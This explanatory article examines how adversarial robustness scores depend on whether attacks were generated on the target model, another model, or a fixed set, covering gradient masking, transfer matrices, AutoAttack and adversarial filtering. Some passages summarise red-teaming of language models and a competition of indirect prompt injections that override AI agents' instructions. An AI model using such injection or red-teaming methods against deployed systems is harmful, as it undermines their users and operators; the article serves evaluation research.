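# Self-generated and cross-model adversarial test sets: how robustness scores depend on which model generated the attacks

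## What are self-generated, cross-model and fixed adversarial test sets?

An adversarial test set is a collection of inputs designed to cause errors in a machine-learning model. The inputs can be photographs with slightly altered pixels, misleading questions, or messages meant to get a chatbot to break its rules. Researchers run a model on the set and score its robustness by the percentage of inputs on which it fails. People use these scores to compare models or to judge whether a defence works.

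The score also depends on where the attacks came from. A tester can develop them on the model under test, develop them on another model, or take them from an existing collection. For example, in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 deepfake detectors, which label an image of a face as authentic or manipulated. They attacked every detector with AutoAttack, a standard package that they used to make tiny changes to manipulated images so that the detector would label them authentic. The altered images succeeded 99.78% of the time on average against the detector they were computed on, and 7.21% of the time against other detectors.

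These detectors are not robust, though the average success rate of 7.21% can make them look so. When Mamede and colleagues let the attacker choose, for each image, the most effective of the 59 versions made on other detectors, average success rose to 91.90%. That figure is an upper bound because choosing so well requires feedback from the target, and an attacker without that feedback should expect less.

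### What the scores measure

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine-learning system into an erroneous output. For images, there is usually a limit on how much the attacker may change the original. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, then x′ counts only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε for some small ε and the model misclassifies x′. In the deepfake experiment ε was 8/255, so no colour value of any pixel could change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Text has no equally simple measure of distance, so somebody has to check that the correct answer hasn't changed.

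The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attempts, that cause the failure in question. Mamede and colleagues compute it for an ordered pair of models, where s is the model on which they computed the attack and t is the model under test:

ASR(s→t) = inputs that t gets right before the attack and wrong after it ÷ inputs that t gets right before the attack

Dividing by only the inputs that t got right before the attack keeps ordinary mistakes out of the attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still answers correctly under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack then spoils 45 of those 90. The attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%. In general, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times (1 − attack success rate), provided the tester attacks only the inputs that the model got right.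 Papers differ in which of the two they report. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, reports the target's accuracy, so a low number in its tables means a strong attack.

The test sets also differ in which attacks they count in the denominator of the success rate, and this can affect the score more than any other difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as email or a code editor. They used indirect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document, webpage or tool result to override the agent's real instructions. Counting every attempt, attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time. The organisers then reran 2,679 attacks, all of which had already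 worked on at least one model, and 45% of these succeeded against the same Gemini model.

Papers also have to specify what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker without inside knowledge of the target can also build a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting attack on the target. An attack transfers when it is found on one model and also succeeds on another.

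A black-box attack can still be made on the target itself. An attacker who sees only a chatbot's replies can try a message, watch it fail, revise it and try again. An attack revised in response to the target's behaviour or its defences is called an adaptive attack. In the deepfake study, however, all the black-box attacks were made on a detector other than the target. Of the 3,600 ordered pairs of detectors, the 60 that pair a detector with itself are white-box, and the other 3,540 are black-box.

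### Attacker, source and target

A single test result can involve up to three models. The attacker model writes or computes the attack. The source model is the one the attack was tuned against, or the one whose failures determined which attacks were kept. The test measures the robustness of the target model.

In a gradient attack on an image classifier, one model tends to be the attacker, the source and the target. The gradient indicates how the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the attack algorithm uses it to choose pixel changes that make an error more likely. When Mamede and colleagues tested a detector on images computed from its own gradients, that detector filled all three roles. When they showed the same images to another detector, the first was still the attacker and source, and the second was the target.

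With language models, the attacker and the target are easier to separate. Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model fail. People did this by hand until *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated much of the work. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. The question writer and the chatbot both ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, under different instructions, so the attacker and the target can be the same model in text as well.

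Their experiment also shows what a source model adds. In the simplest version the writer produced half a million questions with no feedback from the chatbot, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. There was an attacker and a target but no source, because nobody had tuned anything yet. In the most aggressive version Perez and colleagues trained the writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply, and the rate went above 40%. Now the chatbot was the source too. (The questions had also become very repetitive, so the higher figure covers a narrower range of failures.)

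The writer, the source and the target can all be different. A laboratory could have one model write prompts, keep those that broke a second model, and test a third on them. The injection competition came close to this, but with human writers. When the organisers reran a successful attack on a new model, the source was the model that the attack had already broken, and the target was the new model.

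Papers use the word "source" for two of these roles. Carlini and colleagues and Mamede and colleagues use it for the model on which the attacker computed the attack, while Dziemian and colleagues use it for the model that an attack had broken. In *ASSERT* (Mei, Levy and Wang, 2023), a suite of safety tests for language models, the source model writes the misleading text. *ASSERT* distinguishes a "self-adversarial" setting, where the same model writes and receives the text, from a "cross-model adversarial" one, where a more robust model writes for less robust targets. Other authors use the terms "surrogate", "adversary model" or "red LM". The table sorts the cases so far by role.

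| Test | Attacker | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamede and colleagues, own images | detector 1 | detector 1 | detector 1 |
| Mamede and colleagues, transferred images | detector 1 | detector 1 | detector 2 |
| Perez and colleagues, no feedback | Gopher | none | Gopher chatbot |
| Perez and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Gopher | Gopher chatbot | Gopher chatbot |
| Mei and colleagues, cross-model | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | none | Alpaca or Vicuna |
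| Dziemian and colleagues, reruns | people | the model already broken | 15 models |

A test set is self-generated if its attacker model or its source model is the target, and cross-model if neither is. A fixed test set is collected once and reused unchanged on every target. Because "fixed" depends only on how the set is used, a fixed set can be self-generated for one model and cross-model for all the others.

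*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about texts and images, includes a fixed set of 10,093 altered texts from attacks on a model called Jev. It also runs these texts, without further tuning, on five other models. A text counts as broken if any of its altered versions works, and under the stricter of two counts, that version must also pass a check that the correct label still applies. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the strict success rate was 73.5% on Jev and between 16.7% and 38.8% on the other five. Jev may be less robust than the others, or its rate may be higher because the attacks were generated against it, and these figures alone can't show which. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the rate was 64.1% on Jev and 62.5% on Bosun, even though the attacks weren't tuned on Bosun. The samples are small (50 and 114 texts),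 so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

### Three ways into a test set

A model can leave its mark on a test set in three ways, and they distort scores differently.

An attack can use a model's gradients to shape the inputs. It then exploits the directions in which that model is easy to push, and other models may or may not be weak in the same directions. The attack also fails under gradient masking, when adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients don't help the attack find them.

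The model can also write the text itself, in which case the set reflects how well it writes. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested language models as referees for *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop role-playing game, on adversarial cases that other language models had written. Cases by Google's Gemini models caused failures 17.00% of the time on average, compared with 2.11% for cases by OpenAI's GPT models. Part of the gap came from the underlying scenarios, since even neutral versions of the Gemini-written cases led to more errors than neutral versions of the GPT-written ones (6.71% against 0.34%).

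The study found no systematic effect of a model's own family on its failure rate, although the raw rates on self-generated sets differed widely from those on other sets. GPT models failed on 3.53% of the cases written by their own family and 19.30% of the rest, while Gemini models failed on 14.89% and 3.50% respectively. These differences come mostly from how strong each family was at writing attacks. After adjusting for how hard each family's cases were for all models and how robust each family was overall, the failure rate on a family's own cases was 1.11 times the expected rate for GPT, 0.88 times for Claude and 1.11 times for Gemini. The raw GPT figures alone would have wrongly suggested that GPT models are better at resisting attacks from their own family.

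The last way a model can influence a test set is through selection, where its failures decide which items stay in the set, although it doesn't write or shape them. In adversarial filtering, a dataset's makers remove the examples that are easy for a chosen model. In a related procedure, people write questions and get immediate feedback on whether a model has answered them wrongly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with 18 models and found that a model usually dropped several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used the same pretrained model.

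The reinforcement-learning version of the Gopher experiment combined these routes. One copy of the model wrote the questions, and the other copy's failures steered what the first copy wrote.

### Reading a source-target matrix

The clearest way to see the effect of the source is to test every source's attacks on every target and put the success rates in a source-target matrix, with source models as rows and target models as columns. In the invented example below, A, B and C are image classifiers, and all attacks start from the same images and have the same limit on how much they can change them.

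| Attacks made on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| B | 10% | 65% | 60% |
| C | 2% | 20% | 70% |

Within each column, the target model stays the same and the attacks change. Model A fails on 2%, 10% or 60% of the images depending on the source of the attacks, and all three are correct measurements of the same model.

Each row keeps the attacks the same and changes the target model, as happens when a benchmark's makers build a fixed set on one model and publish it. On A's attacks, B does best (55%), then A (60%), then C (70%). On B's attacks the order is A, C, B, and on C's attacks it is A, B, C. The three fixed sets therefore give three different rankings, and A is weaker than B on A's attacks but much stronger than B on C's. Carlini and colleagues warn against this kind of result, where one defence does better than another against one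 attack and worse against a different one. They recommend counting, for each example, whether any of the attacks succeeds. Doing that fairly depends on how the attacks are pooled and weighted, which is a question of test set design.

The self-generated scores, on the diagonal, are nearly equal at 60%, 65% and 70%. The cross-model scores, which average each column without its diagonal cell, differ much more, at 6% for A, 37.5% for B and 65% for C. A comparison along the diagonal changes both the model and the test, so a small difference in scores there could accompany a large difference in robustness, or the reverse.

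A cell outside the diagonal can be low because the target resists attacks in general or because this source's attacks do not suit it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by dividing the transfer rate by the target's own white-box rate. For A's attacks on B, the ratio is 55 ÷ 65, or about 0.85, so they work nearly as well as B's own. For C's attacks on A, it is 2 ÷ 60, or about 0.03, so they succeed only about 3% as often as A's own. The ratio assumes that the target's white-box rate is a fair measure of its weakness, and gradient masking can make that assumption false.

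A's worst-case failure rate on these images is at least 60%, regardless of how it does on the attacks from C, because every successful attack within the agreed limits is a real failure. A reader who took the 2% in the matrix as the measure of A would wrongly conclude that A is almost unbreakable. A score from a weak or badly matched set makes the model look more robust than it is.

The other error is to penalise a model for being the source of the attacks. Suppose a benchmark consists only of attacks made on B. B ranks last because 65% of the attacks succeed against it, compared with 60% against C. Yet B does better than C on the other two sets, by 15 points on A's attacks and by 50 on C's. The 65% is an accurate measure of how often the benchmark's attacks break B, but the comparison with C is unfair because the attacker searched for B's weak points and never searched for C's.

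## When does testing a classifier on its own adversarial examples make it look too robust?

In the invented matrix above, each classifier did at least as badly on attacks made on itself as on attacks made on the other two. This is the normal pattern, because an attacker who can compute the target's own gradients has more information than one who can't. But around 2017 and 2018, researchers repeatedly found image classifiers that held up well on their own adversarial examples and did worse on examples made on other models, so their scores on self-generated attacks overstated their robustness.

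### Any attack gives only an upper bound

A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the correct label for every altered version within the agreed limit. Its true robust accuracy is the share of images on which it is robust. There are too many versions to check them all. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Under a limit of 8/255, each value can take up to 17 settings, so one image has up to 17^3072 versions. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, that calculating true robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Testers therefore use attacks, which search for one version that the classifier gets wrong.

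If an attack succeeds, the model isn't robust on that image. A failed attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists, so the measured accuracy can be too high but never too low, as long as the altered images stay within the limit and their correct label doesn't change.

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images using the model's own gradients, and the model still labels 600 of them correctly. The tester then takes the same 1,000 images, alters them with an attack computed on another model, and finds that 450 survive. Only 400 survive both attacks. (An image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure throughout.)

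| | Survive the transferred attack | Fail under the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the model's own attack | 400 | 200 |
| Fail under the model's own attack | 50 | 350 |

Robust accuracy is at most 40%, lower than the 60% and 45% that the two attacks give separately. The tester gets this figure by taking the worst result for each image and then averaging over the images. Averaging each attack's results first and reporting the lower average would give 45%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image method, but note that in practice the single worst attack often gives a figure very close to it.

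A weak attack can make a classifier with no robustness look robust. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the risk that an attack misses the model's "obscurity" to that attack. They retested several published defences with stronger attacks, including some that need no gradients. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0% for a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, and from 36% to under 1% for one that relies on randomness. Adversarial training with a strong attack stayed close to its original 47%.

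In the worked example, the suspicious images are the 200 that the model misclassified only under the transferred attack. Each had an adversarial example within the limit that the attack on the model itself failed to find.

### How training can spoil the gradients

One explanation lies in adversarial training, the best-known defence against these attacks. During training, an attack alters some of the images, and the model learns to label the altered images correctly. Formally, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

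min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over D(x, x′) ≤ ε of loss(θ, x′, y) ]

where y is the correct label and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum stands for the worst allowed version of each image, which an attack can only approximate. An iterative attack takes many small steps and computes a new gradient for each. That was too expensive for ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, so researchers used a single-step attack. It computes the gradient once and goes straight to the edge of the allowed range.

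A single step works well if the loss rises in roughly a straight line from the original image to that edge. This is approximately true early in training, so the altered images cause errors, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce them.

A model trained on its own single-step adversarial examples can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change to an image raises the loss much. Or its loss can become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there no longer indicates which larger changes do harm, and the single step produces a harmless version of the image. The training loss is low in either case, so training does not favor real robustness. The second way is possible because the same parameters determine both the model's answers and the attacks it trains on.

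When a tester later runs the same attack on the finished model, the attack uses the same misleading gradients and again produces harmless images, an effect called gradient masking. Another model's gradients don't have the same distortion, so the target can still misclassify images computed from them.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A single-step attack produced 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on the ordinary version, but only 7% on a version with single-step adversarial training. The adversarially trained model's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attack. When the attack first took a small random step away from the image and computed the gradient there, the model's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%.

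They also built a source-target matrix from 10,000 test images. Its error rates include the mistakes the models make without any attack.

| Attacks made on | Tested on Inception v3 | Tested on Inception v3, adversarially trained | Tested on Inception-ResNet v2 | Tested on Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
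| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 35.6% | 38.0% | 30.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 36.4% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 25.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% | 50.7% | 30.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 35.1% | 35.9% | 31.9% | 21.4% |

The two ordinary models do worst on their own adversarial examples, while the two adversarially trained models do best on theirs. When each version of Inception v3 is tested on its own examples, adversarial training cuts the error by 43 points, from 69.6% to 26.6%. When both are tested on examples from Inception v4, it cuts the error by 7.5 points.

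The adversarially trained Inception v3 was also a poor source of adversarial examples. Its examples did less damage to the ordinary Inception v3 than those from either of the other ordinary models (36.4%, against 43.8% and 42.1%). If adversarial training had only taught the model to resist one kind of attack, its examples should still have worked on models without that training. They were weak against every model, which suggests that the source model's gradients were bad.

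As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training attacks from other models whose parameters stay fixed. The model being trained can't lower its loss by weakening those attacks. They then tested the trained models on 20 attacks transferred from models not used in training.

| Training of Inception v3 | Error without attack | Error on its own single-step examples | Error under the worst transferred attack |
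|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Adversarial, own examples only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble, with two outside models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble, with three outside models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The three defended versions ranked in opposite orders on the two tests, so someone who looked only at self-generated examples would choose the version that did worst under transferred attacks.

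Ensemble training made the models more resistant to transferred attacks, but not robust in general. White-box attacks that were iterative, or that began with a random step, still broke them about as often as they broke the earlier adversarially trained model.

A defence's average accuracy over many attacks can be much higher than its accuracy against the worst one. In a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, the organisers scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the submitted attacks. The winner averaged 95.3%, but its lowest accuracy against any attack was 11.8%. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy scored at least 53.6% against every attack. It made random changes to each image before passing it to an ensemble-trained model from Tramèr and colleagues.

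### Testing a model on its earlier versions

In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) objected to the usual procedure, in which researchers computed adversarial examples from the finished model and reported its accuracy on them. Those researchers assumed that a model that resists its own examples will also resist examples from earlier versions of itself during training.

To test the assumption, they saved a copy of the model after each of 100 passes through the training data. They computed single-step examples from every copy and tested the finished model on all of them. They call its lowest accuracy for a given limit its worst-case performance. The copies are unusually close substitutes for the target because they have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their parameters. They also take almost no extra work to make.

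The finished models did much worse on adversarial examples made by copies from early in training than on those made by later copies. Masking would produce this pattern if the distortion builds up during training. On CIFAR-100, a classifier with ordinary adversarial training had a worst-case accuracy of 44.04% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Three classifiers with ensemble adversarial training scored lower, at 35.65% to 37.43%.

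Vivek and colleagues also used the saved copies for training. Their method, gray-box adversarial training, takes some attacks from the current model and some from an earlier version of it.

| Training (CIFAR-100) | Worst-case accuracy, limit 8/255 | Worst-case accuracy, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.09% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial | 44.04% | 18.58% |
| Ensemble adversarial (three versions) | 35.65% to 37.43% | 14.26% to 15.98% |
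| Gray-box adversarial | 65.43% | 67.41% |

The last row is suspicious. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so true robust accuracy can't rise when the limit doubles. It can be at most 65.43% at 16/255, so the attacks that gave 67.41% must have missed failures. All the attacks in these tests were single-step, the kind masking defeats most easily. The objection to scoring a model only on its own examples is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that gray-box training solves the problem.

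### When transferred attacks beat white-box ones

An attacker with full access to a model can do everything an outsider can, including training a substitute and transferring attacks from it. White-box attacks should therefore succeed at least as often as transferred ones. If the transferred attacks succeed more often, the white-box attack isn't working properly and the robustness score it gives is unreliable.

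Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this among five signs of masked gradients. The other four are:

- Single-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still doesn't reach 100% success.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

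Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness to white-box attacks, but seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of these seven and broke six completely and one partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so an ordinary gradient attack has no smooth gradient to follow. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. Accuracy was only 67% on examples transferred from another adversarially trained model, a sign that the 80% figure overstated robustness. Athalye and colleagues then built a white-box attack that worked around the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept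 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust.

The transferred attack revealed the problem, but the robustness score it produced was still 37 points too high. A tester who sees a lower score under the transferred attack than under the white-box attack needs to repair the white-box attack, because reporting the transferred score would still overstate robustness, though by less.

A transfer test can also overestimate robustness. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy under a transferred attack although its true robust accuracy was 0%. Testers often compute the attack on the undefended version of a model and then test the defended version on the resulting images. If the defence has only moved the model's weak points, those images no longer exploit them. Carlini and colleagues advise generating the attack on a substitute model as similar to the target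 as possible, and also trying a strong adversarially trained model and a group of models together. They also suggest comparing gradient attacks with gradient-free ones image by image, because a sound gradient attack should succeed on nearly every image where a gradient-free attack does.

The white-box and transferred attacks need to start from the same images, because some images are easier than others to turn into adversarial examples that transfer. Across seven ImageNet classifiers, the choice of 1,000 random starting images could change transfer success by as much as 12.5%. If the two attacks start from different images, a gap between their results may be due entirely to the choice of images rather than to gradients. The per-image count also requires shared images.

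A defence can show none of the five signs and still score well because of bad gradients, since the list doesn't cover every form of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for starting to treat the list as a sufficient test. Athalye and colleagues had warned of this themselves.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

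By 2019, researchers knew how white-box tests went wrong, but each team still chose and tuned its own attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove most of those choices. AutoAttack runs four attacks on the target. Two are iterative gradient attacks that try to increase different loss functions. A third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

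AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, which prevents a careless or hopeful tester from running a weak version. Using four attacks also helps, because Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of them failed badly but at least one always worked well. Even attacks with similar success rates worked on different images, so AutoAttack counts the classifier's worst result on each image. AutoAttack addresses the problem of weak attacks, but it is still a self-generated test because all four attacks use the target as their source.

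Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around it. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Next to each AutoAttack score it shows the best-known robust accuracy, so there is a place to record a lower figure when somebody finds a stronger attack. This second column is necessary because AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the details of a defence, and a sufficiently unusual defence might withstand all four attacks without being robust. (The same difficulty arises with language models, where attackers revise their prompts to get around a particular defence.)

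Testing an image classifier's defence only on its own single-step examples is now uncommon. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness, and transferred attacks have become a supporting check. In a recent example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) test a classifier that starts from random internal states, so its gradients vary from run to run. They use a version of AutoAttack for randomised models that averages over 20 random draws, and they report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. To check for masking, they also use Square Attack, examples transferred from another classifier, and iterative attacks with up to 100 steps.

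That testing is far more thorough than the 2017 evaluations. The result is still only an upper bound on the classifier's robustness, and there is some reason for caution here because in 2018 Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two randomised defences to 0%, after their developers had reported much higher figures. I expect an attack designed for this classifier to be more informative than further runs of the standard ones.

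### A transferred attack needs a suitable source

Transferred attacks are a useful check only if they have a fair chance of working, which depends heavily on the source model. *Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, covers 36 classifier architectures, each with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Its transfer tests use eight of these models as sources and sixteen larger ones as targets, with half of each group adversarially trained. The attacks start from 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

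| Attacks made on | Tested on adversarially trained models | Tested on ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary models | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained classifiers are 48% accurate on attacks borrowed from ordinary classifiers, but only 13% accurate on attacks from other adversarially trained classifiers, so testing them only on the first kind makes them look too robust. The researchers examined which parts of an image influenced the models' answers. In the example they show, the adversarially trained model relied on recognisable parts of the object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while the ordinary model relied more on texture and background. They suggest that adversarially trained models come to rely on the same features, so an attack that disrupts those features in one model disrupts them in others.

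The size of the effect depends on the unusually high limit on how much the attacks could change the input. The models were trained against changes of up to 2/255, but the transferred attacks could make changes of up to 16/255. White-box attacks at 5/255 had already reduced each of the 36 adversarially trained models to below 13% accuracy. The models therefore had little robustness at 16/255, so the success of the transferred attacks is not evidence of masked gradients.

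Djilani and colleagues used a stricter perturbation limit of 4/255 and targets from the RobustBench leaderboard, and they also found that attacks work better when the source matches the target in robustness. GHOST, one of their transfer attacks, succeeded against Swin-L, a highly robust model, 0.53% of the time with an ordinary classifier as the source and 8.16% with a robust one. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, it succeeded 49.36% of the time with the ordinary source and 17.95% with the robust one.

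In *Defense That Attacks*, attacks from adversarially trained models worked better against ordinary targets than attacks from ordinary models did, but in *RobustBlack* they did worse by 35 points on average. The most likely reason is the strength of the adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* used a limit of 2/255, which gives mildly robust models that may still share many weaknesses with ordinary ones, whereas *RobustBlack* used much more robust models as sources. This is a guess, because the attacks and their limits also differed. In both studies, attacks from ordinary models were a poor test of a robust model.

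Adversarial examples transferred from another model, even a well-matched one, rarely beat a sound attack on the target itself. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeded 43.84% of the time, while none of the pure transfer attacks from ordinary source models reached 3%. Against Swin-L, AutoAttack succeeded 25.98% of the time, compared with 8.16% for GHOST with a robust source. BASES, which combines several robust sources and also uses feedback from the target, reached 12.55%. The deepfake detectors showed the same pattern more strongly. The results from 2017 and 2018 are exceptions, in which transferred examples were the harder test because the attack using the target's own gradients was unsound.

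Transferred attacks can change a ranking even when the white-box test is sound. On the RobustBench list that Djilani and colleagues used, the second-ranked defence combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. It did worse against several black-box attacks than much lower-ranked models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary component is responsible, because most of those attacks were also generated using ordinary models.

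## Why does a model score worst on questions chosen because it failed them?

Many adversarial test sets for language models consist of ordinary, unaltered questions that someone selected or wrote because a particular model got them wrong. That model, the source, therefore scores at or near zero. Every other model's score depends partly on how many of the source model's mistakes it shares.

### The arithmetic of selection

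Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A tester who wants a harder test keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong. A now scores 0%, and B's score depends on how many errors the two have in common:

B's score on A's failures = 1 − (errors that A and B share ÷ A's errors)

If they share 100 errors, B scores 50%. If they share 40, B scores 80%, the same as on the full set. We would expect 40 shared errors if the two models' errors were independent, since B gets 20% of all questions wrong. If the tester had kept B's failures instead, B would score 0% and A would score 50% or 80%. In each case, the model whose failures were kept scores lower, even though the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

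Selecting questions this way can even rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose model C answers 950 of the 1,000 questions correctly, but all 50 of its errors are among the 200 questions that A failed. C then scores 75% on those 200. B shares 40 errors with A, so it scores 80%, although it makes four times as many errors as C on the full set. A score on selected questions therefore depends on how much a model's errors overlap with the source model's, as well as on its ability.

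With two source models, the scores depend on how the tester combines the models' errors. Suppose A and B each get 200 questions wrong, 100 of them the same. If the tester keeps only the questions that both got wrong, 100 remain and both models score 0%. If the tester keeps every question that at least one got wrong, 300 remain and each model scores 33%. Both rules apply equally to A and B, but neither allows a fair comparison with a third model that wasn't used to select the questions.

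### How AFLite filters a dataset

Adversarial filtering began as a way to remove questions with giveaway clues. SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, contains sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the second sentences alone. It scored 72.0% without seeing the first sentences, so the wording of the second sentence must often give away the answer.

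AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, removes such examples without anybody having to identify the clues first. It works as follows:

1. Train the source model on a small part of the data, then set that part aside.
2. Use the source model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers, called its representation.
3. Split the examples at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on the representations in one part and let it predict the answers in the other. Do this for many random splits.
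4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

AFLite removes questions that simple classifiers can answer using the source model's representations. The source model never answers the questions itself, so this method selects against it less directly than keeping only the questions a model failed, and the source model's score doesn't fall to zero.

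Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three source models of increasing strength: ESIM, an older network, then BERT, then RoBERTa.

| Accuracy on SNLI | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT throughout, but its lead shrinks from 9.6 points when BERT is the source to 5.6 when RoBERTa is. These figures reflect the effects of both filtered test questions and filtered training data, because the models in each column also trained on filtered data.

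### Eighteen source models and four datasets

Phang and colleagues separated the two effects by changing AFLite to filter only the test questions. Its 64 linear classifiers learn only from training examples, and the filter removes a test question if at least 75% of them answer it correctly. The models under test train on the unfiltered training data, so any change in their scores comes from the selection of questions.

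Each of their 18 models was both a source and a target, which gives a source-target matrix for each of the four datasets. SNLI and MNLI are similar, but MNLI has more varied texts. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each score is an average over three training runs and three filtering runs, to reduce the influence of chance.

The filter usually removed more than half of the test questions in its first round. Stronger source models left harder questions for nearly every model. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest source, a large version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. On three of the datasets, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the source got stronger. One explanation is that a weak source removes the questions that weak models can answer, while a strong source also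 removes some that weak models get wrong.

The models' ranking changed with the source, even among targets unrelated to it. On MNLI and SNLI, strong sources scrambled the order. On the two common-sense datasets, models that did well on the full set still tended to do well on the filtered sets, though not in a consistent order.

Some of this reshuffling is to be expected by chance. With strong sources, all the models' MNLI scores fell between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 questions remained, a score near 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, but 18 models spread evenly over that range would be only 0.6 points apart. Neighbours in the ranking can therefore easily swap places, and Phang and colleagues accept chance as a possible explanation of their results.

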